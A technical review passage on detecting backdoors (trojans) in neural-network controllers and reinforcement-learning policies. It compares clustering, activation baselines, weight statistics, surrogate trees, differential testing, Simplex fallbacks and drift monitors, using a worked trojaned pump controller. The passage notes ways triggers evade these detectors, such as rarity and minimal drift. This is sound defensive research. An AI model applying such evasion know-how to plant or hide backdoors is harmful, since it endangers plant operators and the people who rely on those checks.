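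In the spectral method, the defender looks for outliers along the direction in which the samples' activations vary most. The defender subtracts the average activation list h̄ from each sample's list hᵢ and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix M. The direction of greatest variation is M's top singular direction, the unit vector v that maximizes the length of Mv. Each sample's score is its squared projection onto v, ((hᵢ − h̄)·v)², and the defender flags the samples with the highest scores. The defender must choose how many to flag. Gong and colleagues set the limit at 1.2 times the number of poisoned samples, a number a real defender would not know.

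For a classifier, the defender runs either method on one label at a time. A real stop sign and a speed-limit sign with a trigger on it may both get the label "stop sign", but for different reasons, so their activations should differ. If the defender mixed all the labels together, the much larger differences between labels would hide this difference.

Valve positions are continuous, so the defender has to divide the valve's range into bins to get labels. Suppose the last hidden layer of the trojaned pump controller has three units. Two implement the clean rule, with h₁ = ReLU(5 × level − 1.5) and h₂ = ReLU(5 × level − 3.5). The third, h₃, adds whatever is needed to open the valve fully when all three readings are in their trigger bands, and is 0 otherwise. The valve position is −1 + h₁ − h₂ + h₃.

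| Sample | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, level 0.57 | 1.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Triggered, level 0.57 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Ordinary, level 0.80 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

In the bin for a fully open valve, every ordinary sample has h₁ of at least 2 and every triggered sample has h₁ below 1.5, so clustering has a good chance of separating them. Without bins, the h₁ values of ordinary samples at levels between 0.3 and 0.7 range from 0 to 2, with the triggered samples in the middle. K-means would then separate low tank levels from high ones.

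Narrow bins hold few samples, and wide ones mix different situations. If the tank rarely fills above 0.7, most of the samples in the fully open bin may be triggered, and a rule that flags the smaller cluster would then flag the ordinary samples. An untargeted trojan spreads its triggered samples over many bins.

### Early tests on controllers

Wang and colleagues tried both methods in 2020 on their trojaned traffic controllers. They had screened the triggering speeds and positions in advance using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the genuine data, allowing for each variable's spread and the correlations between variables. The centre of the region that triggers congestion was at a distance of 15.48, well inside the limit of 26.98 they calculated for 99% of the genuine data.

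The tests used 80,000 genuine and 800 triggered samples. For the spectral method, Wang and colleagues sorted the samples into two bins, acceleration and deceleration. In both bins, the scores of the triggered samples fell within the range of the genuine ones. Clustering did not distinguish the poisoned data either, with a silhouette score of 0.74 for the genuine data and 0.75 for the poisoned data.

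The two silhouette scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each score is an average, and only 1% of the samples were triggered. If the clusters stayed the same, a perfect score of 1 on every triggered sample would have raised the average by less than 0.003. The genuine data also split neatly into two clusters, perhaps because stop-and-go traffic and smooth traffic are so different, which left no cluster for the trigger. But plots of the clusters also showed the triggered samples mixed in with genuine ones, so a better score would probably not have made the method work, though finer bins might have. The trojan that causes a crash accelerates the car at about 0.66 m/s² when it should be braking, and Wang and colleagues compared those samples with samples of every other acceleration, in any traffic.

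*BAFFLE*, an attack by Gong and colleagues, is a more natural setting for these methods because the developer has the triggered samples. It targets offline reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, without running the plant. The attacker poisons these recordings. Gong and colleagues poisoned 10% of each dataset and trained nine policies per task, each with a different algorithm. Neural Cleanse missed nearly all of them. The poisoned policies did almost as well as clean ones in normal operation, and further training on clean data barely weakened the trojans.

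Activation clustering and spectral signatures had an average F1 score of 0.14 on the three simulated robots and 0.34 on lane-keeping, where 1 would mean flagging every triggered sample and nothing else. If 10% of the samples they examined were triggered, as in the datasets, flagging 12% at random would have scored about 0.11, so the methods were hardly better than guessing on the robots. Gong and colleagues suggest that the driving trigger was easier to detect because it was a white patch that stood out from the surrounding pixels, whereas the robot trigger consisted of median velocities. Their description of the procedure does not mention grouping the samples by action. If they clustered all the samples together, the two clusters may have reflected different phases of the robot's stride.

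The averages hide large differences between policies trained on the same data. The table gives five examples for activation clustering. The return is the policy's total reward in a run.

| Task and training algorithm | Return without trigger | Return with a 20-step trigger | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping, IQL | 420 | 379 | 0.94 |
| Lane-keeping, BCQ | 221 | 23 | 0.00 |
| Walker2D, CQL | 3,507 | 1,656 | 0.82 |
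| Half-Cheetah, AWAC | 4,201 | 1,150 | 0.00 |
| Hopper, SAC-off | 496 | 497 | 0.23 |

The trigger barely affected the first lane-keeping policy, yet clustering found every triggered sample, and only about one in nine of the samples it flagged was clean. Clustering found no triggered samples for the Half-Cheetah policy, even though the trigger cut its return by nearly three quarters. The size of a trigger's effect on a policy's actions evidently does not determine whether it changes the largest patterns in the network's last hidden layer, so a defender cannot infer from a failed clustering test that any trojan in the policy is mild.

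Newer attacks on offline training do not show whether these methods could work. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of the data for the same three robots and trained policies with three offline algorithms. On Walker2D with the algorithm CQL, presenting the trigger at every tenth step cut the return from 3,430 to 452. They measured lost reward but did not run a trojan detector. They use "stealth" to mean that the policy still performs its normal task well and that offline algorithms, which distrust unusual actions, do not suppress the poisoned samples.

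Their trigger might be easier to detect than the one in *BAFFLE* because it sets one reading to its 95th percentile and leaves strongly correlated readings unchanged. Suppose two readings follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95. If one is at its 95th percentile and the other is at its average, the pair's Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 5.3, whereas 99% of ordinary pairs lie within 3.0. Checking the readings together would catch this before the network acted.

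Zhao and colleagues made the trigger distinctive so that the policy would not confuse normal states with triggered ones. When they used median values instead, the Hopper policy's return without the trigger fell from 1,941 to 978, which they attribute to this confusion. An attacker who hides a trigger among the most common readings therefore risks damaging the controller's normal performance.

### Comparing activations with a clean baseline

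Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, obtained much better results by comparing activations with those from clean runs. They began with a defence that records how clean observations vary and removes anything in a new observation that does not fit that pattern. In Breakout, it removed a white square from the corner of the screen but failed on a trojan whose trigger was a missing tile in the wall of bricks. The missing tile looked like part of the game, although the rules would not produce it.

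Vyas and colleagues then used a different game to test whether such a trigger can be detected in the network's activations. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, avoiding squares of lava, and sees only the squares near it. The trigger, a cross made of lava squares, makes the agent walk into the lava. They recorded the activations of a hidden layer's 256 units while either the goal or the cross was in view, in 1,000 episodes of each kind. Many units had significantly different activations in the two cases.

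From 10,000 episodes without the trigger, the detector learns a lower and an upper limit for each of 64 units, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the unit's activations. In a new episode, it counts the activations outside these limits and raises an alarm if there are too many. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Choosing this version from nine pairs of limits and 80 alarm thresholds required triggered episodes, so a defender who has none would probably do somewhat worse.

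The pump controller helps explain why this worked when clustering had failed. Over a month of logs, h₁ varies constantly with the tank level, while h₃ is 0 except for about twenty seconds. Any method that keeps only the largest variation will discard h₃, but a detector that checks each unit separately will flag it at the first triggered step, because any positive value of h₃ is above its 98th percentile.

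The twenty triggered steps in the logs would also barely move the 98th percentile, since a month contains about 2.6 million seconds and 2% of that is 52,000. This makes percentiles safer than the recorded maximum, which a single triggered step could set. In a trained network, the response to a trigger is likely to be spread over many units that also serve other functions, so the signal would be less clear than in h₃.

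Another difference is that the lava cross trigger was rare in normal play, whereas median velocities and ordinary traffic speeds are common. If a clean agent also responds unusually to rare patterns, the detector would be measuring novelty as well as the trojan. Vyas and colleagues could have tested this by running the detector on the clean agent they trained while the cross was in view, but they do not report doing so.

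For the pump, the same problem would cause false alarms. A unit that responds only when the outlet pressure nears its limit is also inactive nearly all the time, so the detector would flag the safety function whenever it was needed. Even without such events, a 3% false positive rate on ten-minute windows would mean about four false alarms a day, while the trojan activates about once every 35 hours. The method does not depend on labels, so it can be applied to continuous actions without binning them, but the evidence for it comes from a grid world with discrete moves.

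### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis needs no inputs, so the defender does not need to have seen the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe several versions from the TrojAI teams. Most reduce a network to numerical features and train a classifier on the features of many networks known to be clean or trojaned.

The simplest features are the minimum, maximum, average and spread of the weights in each layer. Others come from singular value decomposition, which factors a layer's weight matrix W as UΣVᵀ. The diagonal entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. A trojan may add a direction that the layer stretches unusually strongly.

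The singular values also limit how abruptly a controller's output can change. A ReLU unit never amplifies a change in its input, so the slope of the whole network cannot exceed the product of its layers' largest singular values. The pump trojan has a slope of 80 at the edge of its level band, compared with 5 for the clean rule. In a network with three weight matrices, at least one must therefore have a singular value of 4.3 or more to produce the trojan, whereas 1.7 in each is enough for the clean rule. If the product for a delivered network is below 80, the buyer can rule out this trojan without comparing the network to another one.

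The product will usually be far above the network's real slope, in which case it rules out nothing. A pressure safety function may also need a steep slope, and a trojan can have a gentler one. If the valve begins to open when the temperature is within 0.10 of its band, the slope in temperature can be as low as 6.5. Opening outside the band would make the trojan easier to find in simulated runs but harder to find in the weights.

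Another version skips the features and applies a linear classifier to the weights themselves. It flattens all of a network's weights into one long list T and estimates the probability of a trojan as

1 / (1 + e^(−(w·T + b)))

where training on labelled networks sets w and b. Since there are far more weights than labelled networks, the program first keeps the 25 most informative weight arrays and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. If every network began as a copy of the same pretrained one, it can also subtract the original weights, leaving only what later training changed.

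Networks trained from different random starting weights are harder to compare. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the network's behaviour, so the 500th weight in one network has no particular relation to the 500th in another. Sorting the weights within each array removes this arbitrary order but also discards their positions. On a set of digit-recognition networks with random starting weights, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one set of image networks that had not started from random weights, it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

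In two of TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds, weight-based detection methods reached AUROCs between 0.81 and 1.00. Both rounds used agents that took discrete actions in grid worlds with lava, and teams had more than 200 labelled networks to learn from in each round.

One method needs few or no reference networks. A trojan in a classifier often leaves unusually large positive weights in the last layer, in the row for the attacker's label, so the defender adds up each row and applies a standard outlier test to the totals. The pump's last layer has only one row, for the valve, so there is nothing to compare it with. A robot with six joints has six rows, but they drive different motors, so there is no reason to expect their weights to be similar.

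### Reference networks and spare capacity

The buyer of a one-off pump controller would have to build the reference set by training clean controllers for the pump and planting various trojans in copies, matching the vendor's architecture and training method as closely as possible. On small networks that classify pictures of clothing, 20 reference networks were enough for an AUROC above 0.95. In tests where the trigger differed from those in the reference set, the highest AUROC was still 0.99. These results are encouraging, but all the networks came from the same laboratory and had known architectures. A vendor's network may look unusual only because the vendor used a different training algorithm. Weight analysis is therefore better suited to a laboratory that inspects many controllers for the same machine than to the buyer of one.

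The result is also only a score, without a trigger that the buyer could test or show to the vendor. Reese and colleagues warn that attackers can adjust the weights to avoid detection.

A trojan is easier to detect when the real task uses more of the network. If a small network needs nearly all its weights for a difficult task, an attacker has to make large changes to fit a trojan in. Many small changes can have the same effect in a network much larger than the task requires, and they are hard to distinguish from weights that serve little purpose. In one of TrojAI's comparisons, with the data and trigger type held fixed, detection became less accurate as networks grew. Reese and colleagues caution that size was not the only possible cause, because larger networks yield more features, so the classifier needs more training examples, and the architectures also differed.

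Controllers often have far more capacity than they need. Wang and colleagues used controllers with two hidden layers of 256 units each. A network of that size with the pump's ten inputs has 68,865 parameters, while the clean pump rule needs only two hidden units and 25 parameters. The buyer can reasonably ask the vendor for the smallest network that performs the task.

### Slopes at ordinary readings

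A method by Acharya and colleagues (2023) uses both the weights and some ordinary inputs. According to Reese and colleagues, it is based on the idea that a trojan distorts how an agent values states. In their example, some inputs count strongly against moving forward when a clean agent faces lava, but none do for the trojaned agent, even though its trigger is absent.

The method uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how much a small change in each input changes each output. It computes the slopes of the agent's action scores and value estimates at many clean states. A classifier then combines these slopes with a measure of how undecided the agent is between actions. The classifier ignores the order of the states, so the defender can collect them in any sequence. The AUROC was 0.99 on the fixed lava grid and 0.98 on a randomised one without retuning. The method does not depend on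 a particular trigger, but it needs the value network and labelled agents to learn from. Vyas and colleagues consider the amount of training impractical for most users.

The slopes are easier to obtain for a continuous controller than for a game-playing agent, because the valve position is already a number that varies with the readings. At ordinary levels, the clean pump rule has a slope of 5 in the level and 0 in the other nine readings. An engineer would expect the valve to respond to the level, but if it also responded to vibration, the engineer could ask the vendor why. This check doesn't require any labelled networks.

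Checking slopes would work only if the trojan affects the controller's output outside its trigger bands. If the pump trojan's bands have perfectly sharp edges, its slopes match the clean controller's at every reading outside them. If the valve begins to open within 0.10 of the temperature and vibration bands, both readings have a measurable slope there, but only while the level is in its own band. The engineer should therefore look at the largest slopes in the logs as well as the average, and test combinations of level, temperature and vibration missing from the logs.

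## Comparing the policy with a simpler controller

An engineer who asks why a valve responds to vibration is comparing the network with a simpler, imagined controller. The buyer can make this comparison explicit by fitting a readable surrogate to the network and inspecting the surrogate. The buyer can also use differential testing, which means giving the same readings to the network and a conventional controller and looking at where their commands differ. No published study appears to have tried either method on a trojaned policy with continuous actions. The evidence comes from controllers without trojans and from trojans in other kinds of network, so any conclusions about trojaned controllers are inferred.

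### Distilling the network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether the level is below 0.3, that ends in a command. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe a procedure called VIPER, in which the network is the teacher and the tree is the student:

1. The network controls the simulated plant for several runs, and the program records each state and the network's action in it.
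2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree controls the plant. It makes mistakes, so it reaches states that the network would have avoided. The program records what the network would have done in each of them.
4. The program adds the new records to the old ones, fits a new tree to all of them, and returns to step 3. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree that did best in validation.

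A tree fitted only to the network's own runs would never learn how to recover from the tree's mistakes. VIPER also gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the value of the network's action and the value of the worst available action. In the game Pong, a tree trained with these weights needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, compared with 7,967 nodes without them.

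Pong has three actions. For a simulated half-cheetah robot with continuous joint commands, the tree had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, against 4,189 for the network. Nobody can read a tree of that size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same complaint about deep VIPER trees, and proposes programs that a user can read and edit. (It also lists VIPER as limited to discrete actions, which the half-cheetah tree contradicts.) For the clean pump controller, a program needs only three lines:

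- if the level is below 0.3, shut the valve;
- if the level is above 0.7, open it fully;
- otherwise, set it to 5 × (level − 0.5).

The linear stand-ins that Shi and colleagues use to speed up falsification are programs of this kind. A program that included the trojan would have a fourth line containing three narrow ranges, which an engineer would notice immediately. However, it is hard to get the fitting procedure to produce that line.

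### Why a faithful surrogate can leave the trojan out

A surrogate that agrees with the network on 99.9% of states disagrees on 1,000 states in every million. If the trigger region contains one state in a million, the surrogate can miss it entirely and still reach 99.9% agreement. The same is true of the pump trigger, which covers eight readings in a million.

The trigger may never appear in the training loop. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 runs for Pong. A buyer who does the same with ten-minute pump runs will collect 480,000 sets of readings from 800 runs. If one run in 2,500 activates the trojan, as in the falsification example, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the 800 will.

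Even if the data include a triggered record, the tree may not reflect it, because the fitting algorithm makes one cut at a time and picks the cut that most reduces the squared error. For example, in a tree with 100 leaves, each with a constant valve position, one leaf might cover levels from 0.570 to 0.574 and hold 4,800 records, one of them triggered. Halving the range of levels reduces the squared error by about 0.12. Cutting at a temperature of 0.30 reduces it by only 0.0002, because the triggered record still shares its side of the cut with more than 1,600 ordinary ones. The algorithm therefore keeps dividing the level. The temperature cut becomes the better choice only after about three more halvings, when the tree has some 800 leaves and is no longer readable.

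The weight VIPER gives to triggered states depends on which reward the value network learned. A network that learned the intended reward would give them little weight, since opening the valve for one second barely lowers that reward. If the vendor's network learned the attacker's reward, as BIRD assumes, it would give them a large weight, and VIPER would repeat any triggered records many times in the training data.

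Work on other kinds of network also suggests that students often miss trojans with rare triggers. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), a study of classifiers, finds that a student trained on clean data inherits the teacher's trojan only if the trigger occurs naturally in that data. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in a loop like VIPER's, in which the student writes and a trojaned teacher gives feedback. A student half the teacher's size stayed almost free of the trojan when 1% or 3% of the training prompts contained the trigger, but responded to about 98% of triggers when 10% did. With longer training, the student also learned the trojan at 3%, but still not at 1%. A student as large as the teacher learned it from ten triggered prompts. The pump trigger is 1,250 times rarer than 1%, and a readable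 tree is much smaller than its teacher, so the buyer should expect a surrogate to miss the trojan.

### Using a surrogate that misses the trojan

The buyer can improve the odds by fitting the surrogate to broad inputs, drawing each reading independently from its full range. If the water temperature never changed in the plant's logs, a surrogate fitted to them could not show how the valve responds to temperature. A million independent draws contain only about eight triggered ones if the trigger bands are sharp, but about 288 show some effect if the trojan leaks by 0.10 around its temperature and vibration bands. With broad inputs, however, even a network without a trojan may behave strangely on readings the plant never produces, and the surrogate then uses up nodes describing that behaviour.

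The buyer can also look for states where the surrogate and the network disagree. This works best if the surrogate has failed to copy the trojan. The buyer replays a month of pump logs through the network and the three-line program, and sorts the 2.6 million seconds by the difference in valve position. In the twenty or so triggered seconds, the valve positions differ by 0.55 to 0.75, so these seconds appear near the top of the list, along with any in which the pressure safety function was active.

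When the difference is large, either controller may be wrong. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and a verifier found that the paddle it controlled could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not have this fault.

They repaired the tree by adding a node at the top, and proved in under five seconds that it never loses. The proof covers the tree and not the network, so a buyer who verifies the surrogate should also install it. If the surrogate performs nearly as well as the network and has not copied the trojan, it may be the better controller to run. *TMT* (2026) also uses distillation to remove trojans, by training a copy of a camera-guided robot policy to ignore the trigger. That method needs observations with and without the trigger, so the defender must already have found the trigger.

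### Testing against a classical controller

In differential testing, the reference is a controller that engineers designed without the vendor's network. The usual candidates are:

- a PID controller, which computes its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change;
- a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear formula with gains that minimise a quadratic cost;
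- model-predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead, applies the first step, and plans again.

If π is the network and κ is the reference, the disagreement at readings x is

d(x) = |π(x) − κ(x)|

With several actuators, the buyer scales each command to its actuator's range and takes the largest difference between the policy and the simpler controller. A PID controller has memory, so the buyer has to give it a sequence of readings instead of isolated ones.

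The reference controller can itself be faulty. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, the PID controller for the water tank overshot its target, while the learned controllers held steady. One optimiser made the PID controller fail in all 30 attempts, after about six simulations each. By contrast, in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a classical controller given the true dynamics of an underwater vehicle tracked a pipeline at least as accurately as the best learned policies. A buyer who already has such an accurate reference controller has less reason to buy a learned policy.

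How much a network without a Trojan differs from the reference controller also depends on which reference is used. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) trained a network to imitate an MPC for a simulated chemical reactor, where the command is a coolant flow between 0 and 2. In 99.87% of 34,980 runs, the network's command never differed from the MPC's by more than 0.0051, which was their criterion for success. They also compared the network with an LQR. At the start of one run, the LQR set the flow to one limit and the network set it to the other, so a threshold loose enough to accept that difference would accept any command.

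The MPC comparison is the closest published procedure to the test a buyer needs. From the 34,980 runs, Hertneck and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs from similar starting states would succeed. This is a good guarantee for a network without a trojan, but it does little to rule one out. About 45 runs failed, and a trojan that activates in one run out of 2,500 would account for only about 14 failures, so a network containing one could have passed. The buyer should therefore examine every failed run, which is practical with only 45.

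### Single actions and whole runs

The buyer can compare the two controllers' commands at the same states, or let each controller run its own copy of the plant and compare the results. Suppose the reference is the clean rule and the pump starts at a level of 0.58, with the temperature and vibration inside their trigger bands.

| Second | Level under the trojaned controller | Its valve | Reference valve at that level | Disagreement | Level under the reference |
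|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.580 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.570 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.572 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.569 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.565 |
| 60 | 0.502 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.504 |

The commands differ by up to 0.75, but the two water levels are never more than about 4 centimetres apart, and after a minute they differ by 2 millimetres. A buyer who compared only the final levels would see nothing wrong. The buyer would also miss the trojan by averaging the difference between the commands over a ten-minute run, because the average is only 0.0045, so the buyer should use the largest difference in the run.

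For the wheeled robot of Younesi and colleagues, comparing whole runs is more informative than comparing individual commands. Its network imitates a simple rule that sets the forward speed to 0.2 per second times the remaining distance. One version of the trojan stopped the robot 9 centimetres from the charging point, where the rule would have commanded at most 1.8 cm/s. When the target is a metre away, the rule commands 20 cm/s, so a 10% copying error produces a larger disagreement, 2 cm/s. Some copying error is normal, since even the clean network had a total tracking error of 57.84, compared with 54.82 for the rule. But if each controller drives its own robot for a whole run, only the robot driven by the rule reaches the charger.

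Harm that builds up over time is another reason to compare whole runs. *PolicyCleanse* reports that a trojaned game agent is hard to recognise from its first step after the trigger, but much easier from its total reward after 40 steps or more. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) evaluates controllers by measures of the whole run, such as the worst breach of a limit or the average cost. These measures work even when the two controllers act differently, so they suit a network that the buyer chose for that difference.

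### Setting the threshold

Suppose the vendor's controller adds 0.3 × inflow to the clean rule, so it starts draining before the tank fills. This is the improvement the buyer paid for, and it makes the network differ from the reference by up to 0.3. A threshold of 0.35 prevents the inflow term from causing alarms but still flags triggered readings, which differ by 0.55 to 0.75.

The buyer then tries 375,000 random sets of readings, about three of which activate the trojan. But suppose the pressure safety function opens the valve fully whenever the outlet pressure is above 0.9, the top 5% of its range. This function would push about 15,000 sets over the detection threshold, making the three that activate the trojan hard to find.

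The buyer should ask the vendor to explain the differences, then add them to the reference, which becomes a surrogate written by hand. Once the reference includes the inflow term and the pressure rule, a controller without a Trojan should match it closely. The buyer can then lower the threshold to 0.05, which makes the triggered readings stand out. The buyer should also run the simulator with and without each added term, since a term with no benefit needs a better explanation.

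When a vendor cannot describe its network's improvements as formulas, the buyer can record the largest disagreement in each of many ordinary runs and set the threshold at a high percentile of these values.

A third option is to base the threshold on harm. If the valve position is always within 0.35 of the clean rule, the tank level settles within 0.07 (11 centimetres) of its target, so a trojan that stays below that threshold cannot make the level settle further away. Hertneck and colleagues chose their limit of 0.0051 in this way, as an error under which their MPC design stays stable. In principle, a verifier could prove that a network stays within such a limit for all inputs, but *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) describes this as difficult for deep networks and relies on sampled runs instead.

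Harm-based limits can also be too strict. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an older design method would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could meet. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, a 2023 review, describes a network that had trouble passing a test of this kind at high probability levels but worked well in practice. A buyer who treated every failed test as a sign of a trojan would have rejected that network.

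### Keeping a trusted controller in reserve

A trusted classical controller can also stand by while the network runs the plant. In the Simplex arrangement, a decision module checks each of the network's commands and switches to the trusted controller when the plant comes too close to danger. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this boundary using admissible states, which meet all the safety limits, and recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the plant safe from then on. A car speeding toward a wall may be in an admissible state that is no longer recoverable.

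The decision module has to switch controllers while the state is still recoverable. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lists three ways to do this. The module can switch when the plant comes within a fixed margin of the boundary, simulate one step ahead, or compute the reachable set for one step. None of them requires the module to determine whether a command is correct. Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that a command of unknown correctness is safe to execute if the resulting state stays within the stability margin. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, where a simpler controller based on the 747's backs up the main one.

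For the pump, suppose a trojan opens the valve fully whenever the temperature and vibration are in their bands, whatever the level. The level must stay above 1 metre, and the trusted controller is the clean rule. A fully open valve lowers the level by 0.01 metres per second, and the module switches to the trusted controller when the next step could cross the limit. Starting from 2.4 metres, the tank loses nearly 1.4 metres of water before the switch. The trusted controller then shuts the valve, so the pump never runs dry. But if the module returns control to the network while the trigger is present, the network drains the tank again.

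Other trojans never cause a switch. The original pump trojan turns itself off below a level of 0.55, and the trojan that wears out the valve moves the water by less than 2 centimetres. Simplex therefore limits only the harm that its safety boundary covers. A switch also does not show that a policy has a trojan, because heavy rain or bad tuning can push the plant to the boundary too.

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) used Simplex to defend against deliberate attacks, after the Stuxnet worm had reprogrammed industrial controllers. It puts the trusted controller and the decision module on separate hardware, so the plant stays safe even if malware takes over the main computer. Earlier designs monitored only the plant, but S3A also measures how long the control program takes to run. On a simple pendulum system, it could detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. Timing would probably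 not reveal a trojan in a neural network's weights, because the network performs the same multiplications with or without the trigger.

The separate hardware matters because the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017). If the vendor also supplies the decision module, a trojan there removes the protection. The buyer does not need to see inside the network, however. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that uses no internal information about either controller and relies on checks during operation instead of an advance proof that the backup controller is safe.

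The boundary is the hard part to design. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) observes that the switching rule can only be as good as the description of the recoverable region. A cautious description causes needless switches, and *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) found that interventions can greatly reduce performance. It proposes retraining the network on the interventions.

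Before retraining, the buyer should look at the readings before each switch. If the water temperature was between 0.30 and 0.34 every time, the engineer can test that range.

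## Monitoring the controller's actions step by step

A Simplex module replaces the network only when the plant nears a safety boundary, and the pump trojan never pushes the plant that far. A step-by-step monitor scores every command as the controller issues it, so it could raise an alarm within the first second of the valve opening for no reason. Two monitors from 2026 do this for trojaned policies. BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues, checks the probabilities the policy assigns to its actions. PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, checks whether the combination of readings and action looks familiar. Neither needs access to the network's internals, unlike the detectors that record its activations.

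### Drift in the action probabilities

For BehaviorGuard, the defender records clean runs and computes each action's average probability μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. In operation, the program compares the probabilities at each step t with these averages:

driftₜ = ½ Σₖ ((pₜₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε))²

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a policy chooses between left, stay and right, with average probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 has a drift of 0.25, and one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has a drift of 19.

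The program then reduces a whole run to two numbers, the average drift and a tail statistic, which is the share of steps with rare drift values. To decide what is rare, it uses kernel density estimation: it places a small bell curve on every observed drift value and adds the curves up, so the height at any value shows how common nearby values are. A step belongs to the tail if the height there is below the 5th percentile of the heights in clean runs. Finally, the program standardises both numbers against clean runs and combines them:

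score = (z_drift + z_tail) / √2

The monitor flags a run if its score is above the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs. The false positive rate is then about 5%, as long as later runs resemble the clean runs used to set the threshold. A pump monitored in ten-minute runs would have about seven false alarms a day, or ten for every run that contains the trigger.

The published algorithm estimates the density from the same run it is checking. A trojan that stays active for most of a run would therefore make its own drift values common, and only the average drift would probably reveal it.

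BehaviorGuard can also replace the agent's actions. If the drift exceeds the 95th percentile of clean steps five times in a row, the program starts replacing actions, with a probability of 0.5 at each step, with the most common action at that point in clean runs. This raised the average score of triggered Breakout agents from 33 to 518, above the 445 they scored without a trigger. Calibration and 1,000 test episodes took 35 minutes, compared with almost seven hours for SHINE. The same correction would not suit the pump, because the right valve position depends on the tank level, not on the time since the start of a run. The pump trojan in the earlier example, which lasted four seconds, is also too brief for this correction.

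### Drift without a trigger

Yu and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.90 on four Atari games. They also tested three two-player games between simulated bodies, where ordinary behaviour varies more because it depends on the opponent. The basic score's AUROC was 0.84 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 0.80 in Sumo-Humans and 0.82 in Run-To-Goal-Ants. Adding a third term, which measures how quickly the estimated density changes from one step to the next, raised these to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.97. With the threshold set so that 1% of clean runs caused an alarm, the third term increased the share of triggered runs caught from about half to about 90%.

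These figures compare clean episodes with triggered ones. Yu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a trojaned policy has to shift its action probabilities even without the trigger, so that it can switch reliably when the trigger appears. If that were true, a buyer could find a trojan without ever seeing it triggered.

There is little evidence for this. Drift values were more spread out in trojaned Breakout agents than in clean ones, but more tightly concentrated in trojaned Sumo agents. A buyer would therefore need to know in advance which change to look for, and would also need a clean policy for comparison. A baseline taken from trigger-free runs of the suspect policy would already include any permanent shift, so the comparison would not reveal it.

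A trojan also does not have to cause such a shift, and a coded trojan causes none until its condition is met. For trojans written into the weights, *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* derives a bound on the change in return on clean inputs, and the attacker can make that change harder to detect by using smaller weights on the altered path. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

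### From action probabilities to a valve position

Yu and colleagues describe the two-player games as their continuous-action test, but their formula requires a separate probability for each action, and a joint command has no such list of probabilities. They also name continuous-action policies as future work, so it is unclear how far their results for these games apply to an ordinary continuous controller.

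If the controller returns a bell curve, the defender can replace the list of probabilities with the curve's mean and spread. In many PPO controllers, the spread is a single learned number that is the same for all readings, so only the mean varies. Suppose the pump's valve position averages 0 in clean runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. When the trojan opens the valve fully, five standard deviations from its average, the drift is ½ × 5², or 12.5. But the clean controller also opens the valve fully when the tank is at 0.7, which produces the same drift. The formula compares each action with the average over all states, but the defender needs to compare it with what is normal in the current state. Subtracting the valve position that the clean rule would choose solves this, but it turns the monitor into the differential test from the previous section.

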